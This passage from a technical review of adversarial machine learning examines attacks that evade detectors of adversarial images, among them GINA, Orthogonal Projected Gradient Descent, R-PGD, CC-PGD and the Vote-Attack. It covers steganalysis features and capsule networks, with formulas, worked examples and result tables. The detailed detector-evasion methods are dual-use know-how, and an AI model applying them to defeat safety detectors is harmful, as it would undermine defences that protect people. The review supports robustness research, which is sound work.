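| MiPOD | 4 | 114 | 72% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

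Bonnet and colleagues' text gives the 69.9% as the result for GINA with two allowed values, but the figure matches the table row for four. The attack's success rate against the classifier stayed between 87.9% and 88.8% across the rows, so hiding the perturbation barely reduced it.

HILL and MiPOD, which mainly move changes into busy areas, lowered SRNet's detection rate by only 7 to 11 percentage points, while GINA lowered it by 49 and 73. Changing neighbouring values together was evidently far more effective than placing changes in busy areas. GINA coordinates changes both between neighbouring pixels and between colours, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

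The result for SCRMQ1, the colour version of SRM, bears most directly on Liu and colleagues' argument. SCRMQ1 uses hand-made features and a linear classifier, so it is not a neural network either. But it flagged GINA's images about as often as ordinary photographs, which makes it useless against them. A detector without a gradient has no advantage against an attacker who doesn't use gradients. SRNet, which is a neural network, did better.

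A larger perturbation is not always easier to detect. The perturbations in GINA's four-value images had an average L2 norm of 232, nearly three times the baseline's 84, yet SRNet missed most of these images. FGSM's perturbations were not much larger, at 286, but SRNet detected 93.5% of its images. Bonnet and colleagues judged GINA's changes to be invisible even in the two most heavily altered images that still fooled both EfficientNet and SRNet, though they did not test this with human observers.

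They repeated the test on the EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images. SRNet's detection rate fell from 87.5% for the baseline to 33.5% for GINA with two values and 14.2% with four. The attacker's chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector rose from 9.0% to 61.7%. This classifier was easier to attack undetected than the other one with the baseline method, but slightly harder with GINA, because SRNet detected so few images that the classifier's own resistance mattered more.

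### Replacing the counts with a smooth substitute

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) sought the gradient that Liu and colleagues thought attackers could not obtain. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they attacked a detector that uses Liu and colleagues' SPAM features on ImageNet photographs. Each attack had a randomly chosen target label, and it succeeded only if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image at a false positive rate of 5%. With ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, 98.8% of the attacks succeeded, and with ε = 0.031 all of them did.

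Tightening the threshold until the detector rejected half of all ordinary images reduced the success rates to 54% and 62%, roughly what one would expect if the attacked images looked no more suspicious than ordinary ones. The AUC was almost exactly 0.5 because it was difficult for the attack to make an image look less suspicious than the original.

Bryniarski and colleagues compare these results with a 3% attack success rate in Liu and colleagues' own tests. This comparison makes the original detector look better than it was. The 3% matches the share of FGSM images that plain SPAM missed at ε = 8, but plain SPAM missed about a third of Carlini-Wagner images.

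SPAM is hard to attack with gradients because each pair or run of differences adds exactly 1 to a count, however close it is to the edge of its bin. Bryniarski and colleagues instead had each pair add the actual value of one of its differences divided by the bin's nominal value. In the bin for 2, a difference of 2.4 adds 1.2 instead of 1, and raising the difference to 2.5 raises the contribution to 1.25. The count therefore changes with small changes in the differences, which gives it a gradient. As printed, the formula divides by zero in the bin for 0, so the code presumably handles that bin separately. They trained an auxiliary detector on these smooth features and used its gradients to attack the detector that uses exact counts.

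Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a modified version of Liu and colleagues' system. They replaced the ensemble of linear discriminants with a small three-layer neural network, arguing that the ensemble was not a fundamental part of the proposal. Their formulas also describe pairs of differences, which would give 98 features, whereas Liu and colleagues counted runs of three and had 686. They left out SRM because they expected it to add little, but in Liu and colleagues' tests against Carlini-Wagner, SRM did far better than SPAM. The attack therefore refutes the claim that SPAM features cannot be attacked through gradients, but it does not show how much larger a perturbation would have to be to evade enhanced SRM with its original ensemble.

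It is also unclear how rounding pixels to whole numbers would affect the attack. Bonnet and colleagues insisted on whole-number pixels and returned to the subject in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (2022), but Bryniarski and colleagues do not mention them. An ε of 2.5 levels allows whole-number changes of 1 and 2, so rounding need not defeat the attack, but it could disturb the finely adjusted counts.

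### Why a summed loss stalls

A smooth detector is only half of the attack, because the attacker still has to fool two models with one perturbation. The usual method adds the two losses together and minimises

L(f, x′, t) + λg(x′),

where L measures how far the classifier f is from giving the target label t, g is the detector's suspicion score and λ balances the two. Ordinary PGD avoids such a balance, because its only constraint is the bound ε, and it can enforce that by clipping. A detector adds a second condition that clipping cannot enforce.

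If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering the suspicion score of an image that already passes the detector but still has the correct label. If λ is too small, the search keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while the detector still rejects the image. Bryniarski and colleagues call both errors "perturbation waste", since part of the allowed change goes towards a goal already achieved. The right λ also depends on the image. Even for one image, a single value may not work throughout the search, as Carlini and Wagner had found with their own balancing constant.

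Their simplest remedy, selective gradient descent, attacks one model at a time instead of adding the losses. Each step targets only the classifier until the image has the target label, then only the detector. If the image loses the target label, the attack returns to the classifier. This avoids wasted effort, but the attack can get stuck if each step on one model undoes the last step on the other.

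Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent removes the part of each step that affects the other model. Let u be the direction that does most to fool the classifier, and v the direction that does most to lower the suspicion score. A step on the classifier follows

u − ((u · v)/(v · v)) v,

which is u without its component along v.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with u = (10, 1) and v = (−1, 1). The two directions conflict on the first pixel, and their scalar product is −9. Adding them gives (9, 2), whose scalar product with v is −7, so the combined step would raise the suspicion score. The projection gives (5.5, 5.5). Its scalar product with u is 60.5, so the step still helps to fool the classifier. Its scalar product with v is 0, so a small step leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged.

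When the image already has the target label, the attacker instead removes from v its component along u. The result, about (−0.11, 1.09), lowers the suspicion score with almost no effect on the label. If u and v pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would be left after the projection and the attack would stop. But an image has far more than two pixels, so there are usually many directions that help with one model and hardly affect the other.

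Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attack on four published detectors. Besides the SPAM detector, these were:

- Honeypot, which trains weaknesses into the classifier on purpose and rejects images whose internal activity shows that an attack has exploited them;
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), a second network that reads the activity of the classifier's later layers;
- the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that first transforms the image.

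The table gives success rates at a false positive rate of 5%. Bryniarski and colleagues took the earlier figures from the designers' own tests.

| Detector | Images | Earlier figure | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
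| SPAM | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

The projection did not always help. Against DLA at the smaller bound, selective steps succeeded more than twice as often as orthogonal ones. The SPAM detector processed only about one image per second, so Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack on it, and their results do not separate the effect of the projection from that of the smooth counts. They advise against applying the method blindly to other detectors.

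### Estimating the gradient by trial changes

In 2017, Chen, Tondi and colleagues published an attack on a support vector machine trained on SPAM features, before Liu and colleagues described the problem as open. The attack came from image forensics, where detectors look for signs of editing and attackers try to pass edited pictures off as originals. It requires only the detector's score.

The attacker raises one pixel by 1, records how much the score changes, and restores the pixel before testing the next. The recorded changes estimate the gradient. Raising a pixel by a whole level moves some differences into other bins and so changes the score, whereas the infinitely small change described by a true gradient would leave every rounded value and count the same. The attacker then alters only the pixels with the strongest effect and repeats the procedure if necessary.

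This takes a lot of computation. At one image per second, the speed of Bryniarski and colleagues' detector, a single estimate for a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take about 42 hours. The attacker can reduce this time by updating only the few counts that each pixel change affects. Liu and colleagues' ensemble would be harder to attack this way, because changing one pixel might not change any discriminant's vote, but an attacker with the ensemble's parameters could use the discriminants' underlying scores instead.

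Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, compared this attack with one that uses a smooth substitute. They called theirs the first white-box attack on SPAM-based detectors, although Bryniarski and colleagues had published one two years earlier. Their version of SPAM rounds each residual to one of three levels and counts combinations of four. When computing the score, the attack uses the exact counts. When computing the gradient, it divides each combination among all the bins, giving more to the nearest ones:

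share of bin t = exp(−α × distance to t) / Σᵢ exp(−α × distance to i).

The constant α sets how sharply the shares favour the nearest bin. Suppose the bins are centred on −4.5, 0 and 4.5, and α is 0.3, the value Lorch and colleagues used. Raising a residual from 1 to 2 leaves it in the middle bin, so the exact counts don't change. But the top bin's share rises from 27% to 41%, so the attacker can see which way to change the pixel. A large α approximates the exact counts more closely than a small one, but it makes the gradient vanish.

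Lorch and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 greyscale patches of 512 by 512 pixels that they had enlarged by a factor of 1.3. The detector was a support vector machine that separated enlarged from original patches without error. Both attacks made it classify all 100 enlarged patches as original and produced whole-number pixel values. The average root-mean-square change was 0.207 for the trial-change attack and 0.193 for the smooth one. Altering 4% of the pixels by 1 would give a change of 0.2.

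Lorch and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, requiring each attacked patch to score at least as well as the 90th percentile of genuine originals. A defender using this threshold would reject nine out of ten originals. The trial-change attack still succeeded every time and the smooth attack 99% of the time, with average changes of 0.496 and 0.355 respectively.

These attackers had an easier task than attackers who must also fool an image classifier, and the detector had only 50 features. Lorch and colleagues did find SPAM features harder to evade than features learned by a neural network. This supports Liu and colleagues' later wording of their claim, that such attacks are hard, but not their earlier wording.

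### Retraining the detector

SRNet was trained only on FGSM images, with no steganographically hidden perturbations, which may partly explain GINA's success. Bonnet and colleagues left retraining the detector on images with such perturbations to future work. Their table therefore shows that a detector trained on a crude attack misses a well-hidden one, but not that the hidden one is undetectable.

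There is reason to expect that retraining would help, because GINA's perturbations are large by the standards of steganography. If every change were of size 1, an L2 size of 232 would mean altering 53,824 of the 150,528 colour values, or 36%. If every change were of size 2, the share would be about 9%. In comparison, the messages that Pevný and colleagues used to test SPAM changed about a quarter of the pixels by 1. Steganalysts have designed detectors for this kind of disturbance.

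The attack is also somewhat predictable, because it favours places where the classifier's gradient and the local noise are both large. A defender with the classifier's parameters can estimate both from the image he receives. He could use the estimates to build a map like Liu and colleagues' modification probability map, which depends on the classifier but does not account for how well each pixel would hide a change.

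Bonnet and colleagues later described the attack more cautiously. In the 2020 abstract, they call the perturbations "statistically undetectable". In *Forensics Through Stega Glasses* (2021), a follow-up that also covers detectors from image forensics, they call them "less statistically detectable" but still conclude that steganographic costs are an effective way to evade detection.

Retraining would not be a lasting defense, because the attacker can adapt to the new detector. In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) studied this repeated adaptation in steganography by alternately improving the images carrying hidden messages and the detectors. In each round, the sender chose the versions of his images that the best detector so far found hardest to detect. The researchers proved that this process converges. Starting from J-UNIWARD,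 a method of hiding messages in JPEG files, it raised the error rate of Xu-Net, a neural network for steganalysis, from 7% to 20%.

An error rate of 20% clearly helps the sender, but it is well below the 50% that guessing would give on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. If adversarial images behaved the same way, a retrained detector would recover some, but not all, of the performance it lost to GINA. The comparison is imperfect because a steganographer only has to embed a message, while an attacker also has to make the classifier mislabel the image, which leaves less freedom to choose inconspicuous changes.

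Bernard and colleagues also tested a linear classifier with hand-made features, which the sender had not targeted. Images designed to evade neural networks raised its error rate from 10% to 23%, as large an increase as Xu-Net's.

For adversarial images, the closest evidence on retraining comes from Lapid and colleagues, whose neural-network detectors improved greatly after training on Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent, at least against similar attacks. Their study did not include a steganalysis detector. Liu and colleagues left open the problem of second-round attacks, but Kheddar and colleagues list a 2022 detector that combines several kinds of feature specifically to resist them.

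A defender can also try to reject unusual images without training on any attack. Lorch and colleagues examined one such system, the one-and-a-half-class classifier. It combines an ordinary two-class detector with a model of what original images look like and a model of what edited images look like. A final model then decides from their three scores, so an attacker should have to get an image past all three at once.

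In practice, the final model sometimes accepted images that all three of the others had classified as edited. Its designers had tuned it to accept as many originals as possible, which made its boundary too loose. They had also left the three scores on different scales, so the score with the widest range dominated the decision. When an attacked patch only had to cross the boundary, evading the combined system took a root-mean-square change of 0.224, compared with 0.193 for the two-class detector alone. But when the patch had to score as well as the lowest 1% of genuine originals, the combined system was easier to fool, requiring a change of 0.236 compared with 0.282.

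Lorch and colleagues replaced the final model with a simple rule that accepts an image only if each of the three scores passes its own threshold. They report that this made evasion harder but not impossible. They describe the aim of such systems as forcing attackers to make larger changes, which the defender is more likely to notice.

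## Attacks designed against capsule detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues had to replace the exact counts in SPAM features with a smooth substitute to attack them with gradients. An attack on a capsule detector needs no substitute, because the classifier and decoder are both neural networks and the distance between an image and its reconstruction changes smoothly with the pixels. An attacker who has the parameters can therefore compute how each pixel affects the suspicion score. *Fragile Reconstruction* takes the same approach to detectors of AI-generated images, treating reconstruction and detection as one differentiable function.

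The designers of the capsule detectors knew about this weakness and built the first attacks on it themselves.

### The reconstructive attack

Frosst and colleagues published R-BIM in the same 2018 paper as the detector. R-BIM works like BIM but also lowers the reconstruction error. It changed the label much less often than BIM did, especially on the capsule network, but the detector failed to catch strong attacks on SVHN.

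In 2019 Qin and colleagues developed R-BIM into R-PGD, which splits every step into two stages. For an untargeted attack, the stages are

1. δ ← clip(δ + cβ · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y))),
2. δ ← clip(δ − c(1 − β) · sign(∇d(x + δ))).

Stage 1 takes an ordinary PGD step away from the correct label y. Stage 2 lowers d, the distance between the image and the reconstruction from the class the network now predicts. Clipping keeps every pixel change within ε. The step size is c, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how it is divided between the two stages.

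Suppose c = 0.01 and β = 0.75. If brightening a pixel helps both to change the label and to improve the reconstruction, the pixel rises by 0.0075 and then by 0.0025, or 0.01 in total. If brightening it helps to change the label but worsens the reconstruction, the pixel rises by 0.0075 and then falls by 0.0025, a net rise of 0.005. With β = 0.25, the same pixel would end up 0.005 darker. Because the sign operation discards the size of each gradient, the stage with the larger share of the step determines the pixel's direction whenever the two stages conflict, even if the pixel has little effect on that stage's objective.

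In the targeted version, stage 1 moves towards the target label. Qin and colleagues also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two losses in a single stage, but this attack was weaker. They tuned β for each network and dataset to get the highest undetected rate.

R-PGD still wastes some of the allowed perturbation because it carries out both stages at every step, even when the image already has a wrong label or passes the detector. Two years later, Bryniarski and colleagues introduced selective gradient descent, which avoids this waste, but they did not try it on a capsule detector.

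### Results on digits, clothes and house numbers

The table gives R-PGD's success rate and then its undetected rate, in per cent, at a false positive rate of 5%. The bounds are the same as in the earlier PGD tests.

| Images | Network | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CapsNet | 50.7 / 33.7 | 88.1 / 37.9 |
| MNIST | CNN+CR | 98.6 / 68.1 | 99.4 / 87.7 |
| MNIST | CNN+R | 95.5 / 71.2 | 95.1 / 70.5 |
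| Fashion-MNIST | CapsNet | 53.7 / 29.8 | 84.9 / 75.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+CR | 78.1 / 72.0 | 91.5 / 86.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CNN+R | 94.6 / 88.4 | 98.9 / 90.0 |
| SVHN | CapsNet | 82.0 / 79.2 | 98.9 / 97.5 |
| SVHN | CNN+CR | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.9 / 99.5 |
| SVHN | CNN+R | 99.5 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

(The paper's main text gives 89.8 / 84.4 for the targeted attack on CNN+CR with Fashion-MNIST. Its appendix lists those figures under untargeted R-BIM, so the main text probably copied the wrong entry.)

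The capsule network has the lowest undetected rate in every column, but how well it defends depends on the images and the attacker's goal. On MNIST, about a third of all attacks fooled the network undetected, whereas no PGD attack had done so. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate was 29.8% when the attacker needed one particular wrong label and 75.5% when any wrong label would do. On SVHN, the detector was almost useless, since 97% of the successful targeted attacks and 99% of the successful untargeted ones got past it.

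Much of the capsule network's lead over CNN+CR comes from its classifier. In the targeted MNIST test, the attack fooled the capsule network about half as often, so its undetected rate was also about half as high. The capsule detector caught about 34% of the successful attacks, and CNN+CR's detector caught 31%. In the untargeted MNIST test, the capsule detector did better, catching 57% of the successful attacks compared with 12% for CNN+CR's.

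Qin and colleagues write that R-PGD evades detection but has a much lower success rate than PGD. The drop was large only on MNIST, where success against the capsule network fell from 86% to 51% for targeted attacks and from 99% to 88% for untargeted ones. On the other two datasets, it fell by about two percentage points or less.

An attacker could also do better than R-PGD. For targeted attacks on SVHN, the Carlini-Wagner attack had an undetected rate of 90%, compared with 79.2% for R-PGD, even though it ignores the detector. The two are not strictly comparable, because Carlini-Wagner has no fixed bound. But Qin and colleagues did not test a version of Carlini-Wagner that also lowers the reconstruction error.

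In a black-box test on MNIST, only 1.0% of targeted and 2.4% of untargeted R-PGD images fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 11.0% and 24.9% for CNN+CR. By contrast, Demchenko and colleagues found that their attacks on reconstruction-based detectors of AI-generated images transferred from one detector to another.

### The CIFAR-10 curves

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave the capsule network a deeper decoder and attacked it with ε = 8/255. They reported the results only as curves of the undetected rate against the false positive rate. The curve was much lower for black-box R-PGD than for white-box R-PGD.

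Qin and colleagues also compared three ways of feeding the decoder. The usual mask gave the lowest undetected rates. DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network that gives its decoder only the winning vector, without zeros for the other capsules, did slightly worse, and a decoder that received every capsule did worst. They concluded that information about the predicted class makes the detector more robust.

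The comparison has the same weakness as the one between CNN+CR and CNN+R, since the mask also limits how much the decoder receives. On MNIST, the mask did not always lower the undetected rate. Under untargeted R-PGD, the rate was 87.7% for CNN+CR, compared with 70.5% for CNN+R, which has no mask.

### CC-PGD and the three-part detector

Qin and colleagues attacked the three detectors of their 2020 system with CC-PGD, which keeps the two stages but replaces the reconstruction error in the second stage with

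α₁ · (distance to the winning capsule's drawing) − α₂ · (average distance to the other capsules' drawings) + α₃ · (cycle loss).

The first term targets the global threshold detector, the second the local best detector and the third the cycle-consistency detector. The attack worked best with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = 20, so the final version does not directly target the local best detector. Qin and colleagues suggest that the first two terms conflict because all the reconstructions use the same background capsules, so a change that improves the winning capsule's reconstruction tends to improve the others too.

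The average may also be the wrong quantity, because the local best detector rejects an image if even one rival drawing is closer than the winner's. In the earlier example of a 4 that the network reads as a 3, the winner's drawing is at a distance of 3.2 and capsule 4's is at 2.8. If the other eight drawings are all at 4.4, the average for the nine rivals is 4.2, well above 3.2, but the detector still rejects the image because of capsule 4. An attacker could instead penalise only the closest rival drawing, and only while it is closer than the winner's.

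On CIFAR-10, CC-PGD fooled the classifier 46.8% of the time, and 28.9% of all attacks also passed the three detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. About 62% of the successful attacks therefore went undetected, up from about 45% for PGD. On SVHN, the success rate fell from 96.0% with PGD to 69.0% with CC-PGD. The undetected rate rose from below 10% with PGD, but Qin and colleagues show the new rate only in a plot.

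The capsule system did clearly better than the two other detectors in the comparison, which missed about 98% of detector-aware attacks. But those attacks fooled the classifier nearly every time, so counting only successful attacks, the capsule system missed 62% and the other two still missed about 98%.

CC-PGD images also transferred to another copy of the network 12.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 37.0% on SVHN. Qin and colleagues report that the undetected rate in this black-box setting was about half the white-box rate. The white-box undetected rate on CIFAR-10 was 28.9%, and half of that is slightly more than 12.9%, so nearly every black-box attack that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier must also have escaped detection.

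Qin and colleagues tested CC-PGD more carefully than many attack designers do. Its success rate levelled off after about 200 steps and reached 100% once ε exceeded 50/255, as expected when the attacker can change the image freely. Two stages again worked slightly better than one. However, they used only targeted attacks and did not try a gradient-free one. On Fashion-MNIST, switching to untargeted attacks had more than doubled the undetected rate of the 2019 capsule detector.

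### Are capsule networks harder to fool?

The capsule detectors' low undetected rates are partly due to the classifier, so they depend in part on how well capsule networks resist attack. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) compared capsule networks with convolutional networks that were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but did not test the detector.

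Two of the four attacks were DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with random target labels. A third, the boundary attack, uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network mislabels, then takes random steps along the edge of the mislabelled region, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original. The fourth averages FGSM perturbations until accuracy falls below 50%, which produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the network mislabel many images.

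Each cell gives the average L2 size of the perturbations, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network.

| Images | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
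| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Capsule networks look more robust than convolutional networks on nearly every dataset when tested with DeepFool and the universal perturbations, but only on MNIST when tested with the other two attacks. Michels and colleagues concluded that a good enough attack fools capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones.

Misleading gradients in the capsule networks may explain why the attacks disagree. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it should need smaller changes than a targeted attack. It always did on the convolutional networks, but on the capsule networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN it needed larger changes than the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool therefore missed smaller perturbations that existed. Carlini-Wagner found them even though it also uses gradients, which weakens this explanation.

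### Attacking the votes

Gu and colleagues designed the Vote-Attack in 2021 to get around misleading gradients. They first examined how a PGD attack on a capsule network's output changes the votes inside the network. For ordinary images, most votes for the correct class point in roughly the same direction as that class's output. After the attack, most of these votes are nearly at right angles to it and contribute little, while the votes for the strongest wrong class grow longer and gain weight.

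The attack therefore targets the votes directly and leaves out routing. For each class, the attacker

1. computes the votes of all N primary capsules,
2. takes their plain average,
3. squashes the average and treats its length as the score for the class,
4. changes the image to raise the classification loss computed from these scores.

Any standard attack can carry out the last step. The attacker uses the shortcut only to find the perturbation, and the attack still succeeds only if the image fools the complete network, including routing.

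Gu and colleagues tested the method on a capsule network built on ResNet18, a common convolutional network. The table gives the network's accuracy on attacked images, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN for FGSM and PGD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Images | Target of the attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | output capsules | 44.6% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
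| CIFAR-10 | votes | 26.2% | 4.83% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | output capsules | 58.3% | 34.8% | 44.3% |
| SVHN | votes | 49.2% | 8.1% | 27.9% |

PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet18 to about zero on both datasets, so the capsule network still did slightly better. Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust, because it has more parameters and a better attack might remove the difference.

The attack's success depends on how it combines the votes. Squashing each vote before averaging worked about as well as the main version, leaving 4.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left 43.3% accuracy, because a few votes dominated the gradient. Skipping routing also cut PGD's running time from 472 to 415 milliseconds per image.

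### Using the votes against the detector

Gu and colleagues then combined the Vote-Attack with the two-stage reconstructive attack and tried it on the original capsule detector. These are the success and undetected rates for untargeted PGD, in per cent:

| Images | Target of the attack | Ignoring the detector | Evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | output capsules | 77.9 / 33.1 | 77.2 / 57.8 |
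| MNIST | votes | 93.4 / 34.1 | 93.4 / 67.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | output capsules | 90.6 / 51.4 | 89.7 / 78.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | votes | 94.7 / 55.3 | 95.6 / 86.1 |
| SVHN | output capsules | 99.6 / 92.2 | 97.8 / 94.7 |
| SVHN | votes | 99.9 / 93.3 | 100 / 96.8 |

FGSM gained more from attacking the votes, because it had fooled the capsule network less often. On Fashion-MNIST, the undetected rate of detector-aware FGSM rose from 37.2% to 66.5%.

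The Vote-Attack improves on attacks against the output capsules almost entirely by fooling the classifier more often. Among PGD attacks that fooled the classifier on Fashion-MNIST, 87% of those on the output capsules and 90% of those on the votes escaped detection. On MNIST, the figures were 75% and 72%. Lowering the reconstruction error had already removed most of the detector's protection, and the Vote-Attack then removed much of the classifier's protection.

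With the new attack, the capsule network also became easier to attack than CNN+CR on Fashion-MNIST. The undetected rate was 86.1% against the capsule network, while the reconstructive attack's rate against CNN+CR was 81.2%. This contradicts Qin and colleagues' claim that capsule networks always do better.

The two teams got different results even with similar attacks. On MNIST, no PGD attack designed without regard to the detector escaped it in Qin and colleagues' test, but 33.1% did in Gu and colleagues' test. For untargeted reconstructive attacks on the output capsules, the undetected rate was 37.9% in Qin and colleagues' test and 57.8% in Gu and colleagues'. Perturbation size may explain the difference. On SVHN, Gu and colleagues apparently used a perturbation bound (ε) of 0.047, less than half of Qin and colleagues' 0.1, and the undetected rate of ordinary PGD was 92.2% instead of 68%.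 The decoder cannot reproduce noise, so a large perturbation makes an attack easier to detect. If this explains the difference, an attacker could evade the detector more often by choosing a smaller ε.

### Hidden gradients or human-like features?

Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing obfuscates the gradients. Each routing pass recomputes the weights from the votes, so a change to one pixel affects the output through several rounds of reweighting. The fall from 17.3% to 4.83% shows that the ordinary attack missed many adversarial images, but not that routing was the cause.

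The Vote-Attack may also work partly because it avoids the flat part of the squashing function. In the CIFAR-10 network, 1,024 primary capsules vote, and on the first pass each vote has a weight of 0.1. The network squashes the weighted sum, which is about 100 times as long as the average that the Vote-Attack squashes. If the sum has a length of 5, making it 10% longer raises the squashed length by only 0.7%, compared with 21% for an average with a length of 0.05. Gu and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

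*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of DeepCaps trained with and without repeated routing. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded less often without repeated routing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if routing made attacks fail. Its success rate was 74.0% without repeated routing and 86.8% with it on MNIST, and 84.1% and 98.8% on traffic signs. Under PGD, the version with repeated routing held up somewhat better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner test was weak, with at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 in Qin and colleagues' tests. The results are evidence against routing as the main source of robustness, but they don't show whether routing hides gradients in a network that uses it.

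Qin and colleagues instead suggest that capsule networks rely on features closer to those people use. If so, an attacker would have to make the image look like another class. Some of the undetected images do, so it is unclear whether they still count as adversarial. On Fashion-MNIST, the success of targeted R-PGD against the capsule network depended strongly on how similar the source and target classes look. Its success against the convolutional networks varied much less between classes.

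A weak attack could produce the same pattern. If an attack succeeds 95% of the time, as R-PGD did against CNN+R, it must succeed on similar and dissimilar pairs alike. If it succeeds only 54% of the time, as it did against the capsule network, the easy pairs can have a noticeably higher success rate than the rest. Repeating the comparison with the Vote-Attack would help decide between the two explanations, because differences caused only by a weak attack should shrink. Gu and colleagues made only a visual comparison on SVHN. With both attacks, some digits began to look like the target, while large digits and those with thin strokes were hard to change.

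The two accounts are compatible, because a network could use human-like features and also have misleading gradients. But the features may owe little to routing. In a separate study of capsule components, Gu and colleagues changed single numbers in the decoder's input code and looked at the resulting images. Class-conditional reconstruction and squashing made the numbers correspond to visible properties such as rotation and stroke thickness, while routing weakened this link. A convolutional network with the first two components did better on this measure than the capsule network. Testing that network against R-PGD would show whether meaningful codes make evasion harder, but the study did not examine adversarial robustness because attacks and defences were changing too fast for a solid conclusion.

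*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a later finding that every routing method proposed so far performs worse than uniform or random routing. Designers of capsule networks still report robustness mainly under standard attacks. *OrthCaps* (2024) reports 9% higher accuracy than the original capsule network under 40 steps of PGD, and *MSPCaps* (2025) relies on FGSM and ten steps of BIM. Michels and colleagues' results show that testing with only a few gradient attacks can be misleading.

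### The 2020 system without an outside audit

No outside team appears to have published an attack on the 2020 system with its three detectors, so its best result, an undetected rate of 28.9% on CIFAR-10, comes from its designers' own attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen other defences and found that the designers' own tests had overestimated the robustness of all of them.

The Vote-Attack would probably add little against the 2020 network, which probably counts every vote equally because it uses a single routing pass. Its last layer has 16 input capsules and 25 output capsules, so each vote would have a weight of 1/25. The weighted sum of the 16 votes would then be 16/25 of their average, so attacking the average would be almost the same as attacking the output.

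That also means routing cannot explain why PGD fooled this network only 49.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Gu and colleagues' targeted PGD attacks made an ordinary ResNet18 give the target label nearly 100% of the time, at almost the same bound. The 2020 network may be harder to fool, or something else may be weakening the attack, possibly its step size. Each step is 2.55/255, almost a third of the allowed change, which may be too coarse for an attack that has to fool a classifier and evade three detectors at once. An auditor could try smaller steps, drop the target label, penalise only the closest rival drawing, and run a boundary attack that treats a rejected image as a failure.

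## Human labelling of images that escaped detection

The undetected rate counts an image as a failure if the network gives it the attacker's label and the detector does not flag it. This assumes that the attacker's label is wrong. But if an attack alters a picture of a 4 until people see a 3, the network is right to label it a 3, and the detector should not flag it. "Deflecting Adversarial Attacks" calls this outcome deflection and argues that it accounts for many of the attacks its capsule detectors missed.

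### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An image is adversarial only if the network's label differs from the one people would give it.
2. Many attacks that escape the capsule detectors look to people like the target class.
3. For those images, the network's label is correct and accepting them is not an error.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues state the first premise formally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Let O(x) be the label people would give the image x, or ⊥ if they would give it none. In the broadest sense, x′ is adversarial for a classifier f if f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Because nobody can compute O, researchers normally test for f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε instead. This substitute works only if no change within ε alters the label people would give.

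Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits specifically to change people's answers, and showed that the condition fails on that dataset. Their automated method slightly rotated and shifted digits from other classes, then used the one closest to the original as a guide. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling the image agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the bound used in the capsule tests on MNIST, the automated method succeeded 21% of the time and changes made by hand succeeded 26% of the time. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

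A classifier can therefore be wrong to keep the original label. One network was provably 87% accurate on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4, as long as the original labels counted as correct. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-made images.

A better distance would not easily solve this. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, copying the label of the nearest labelled image would classify any new image correctly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

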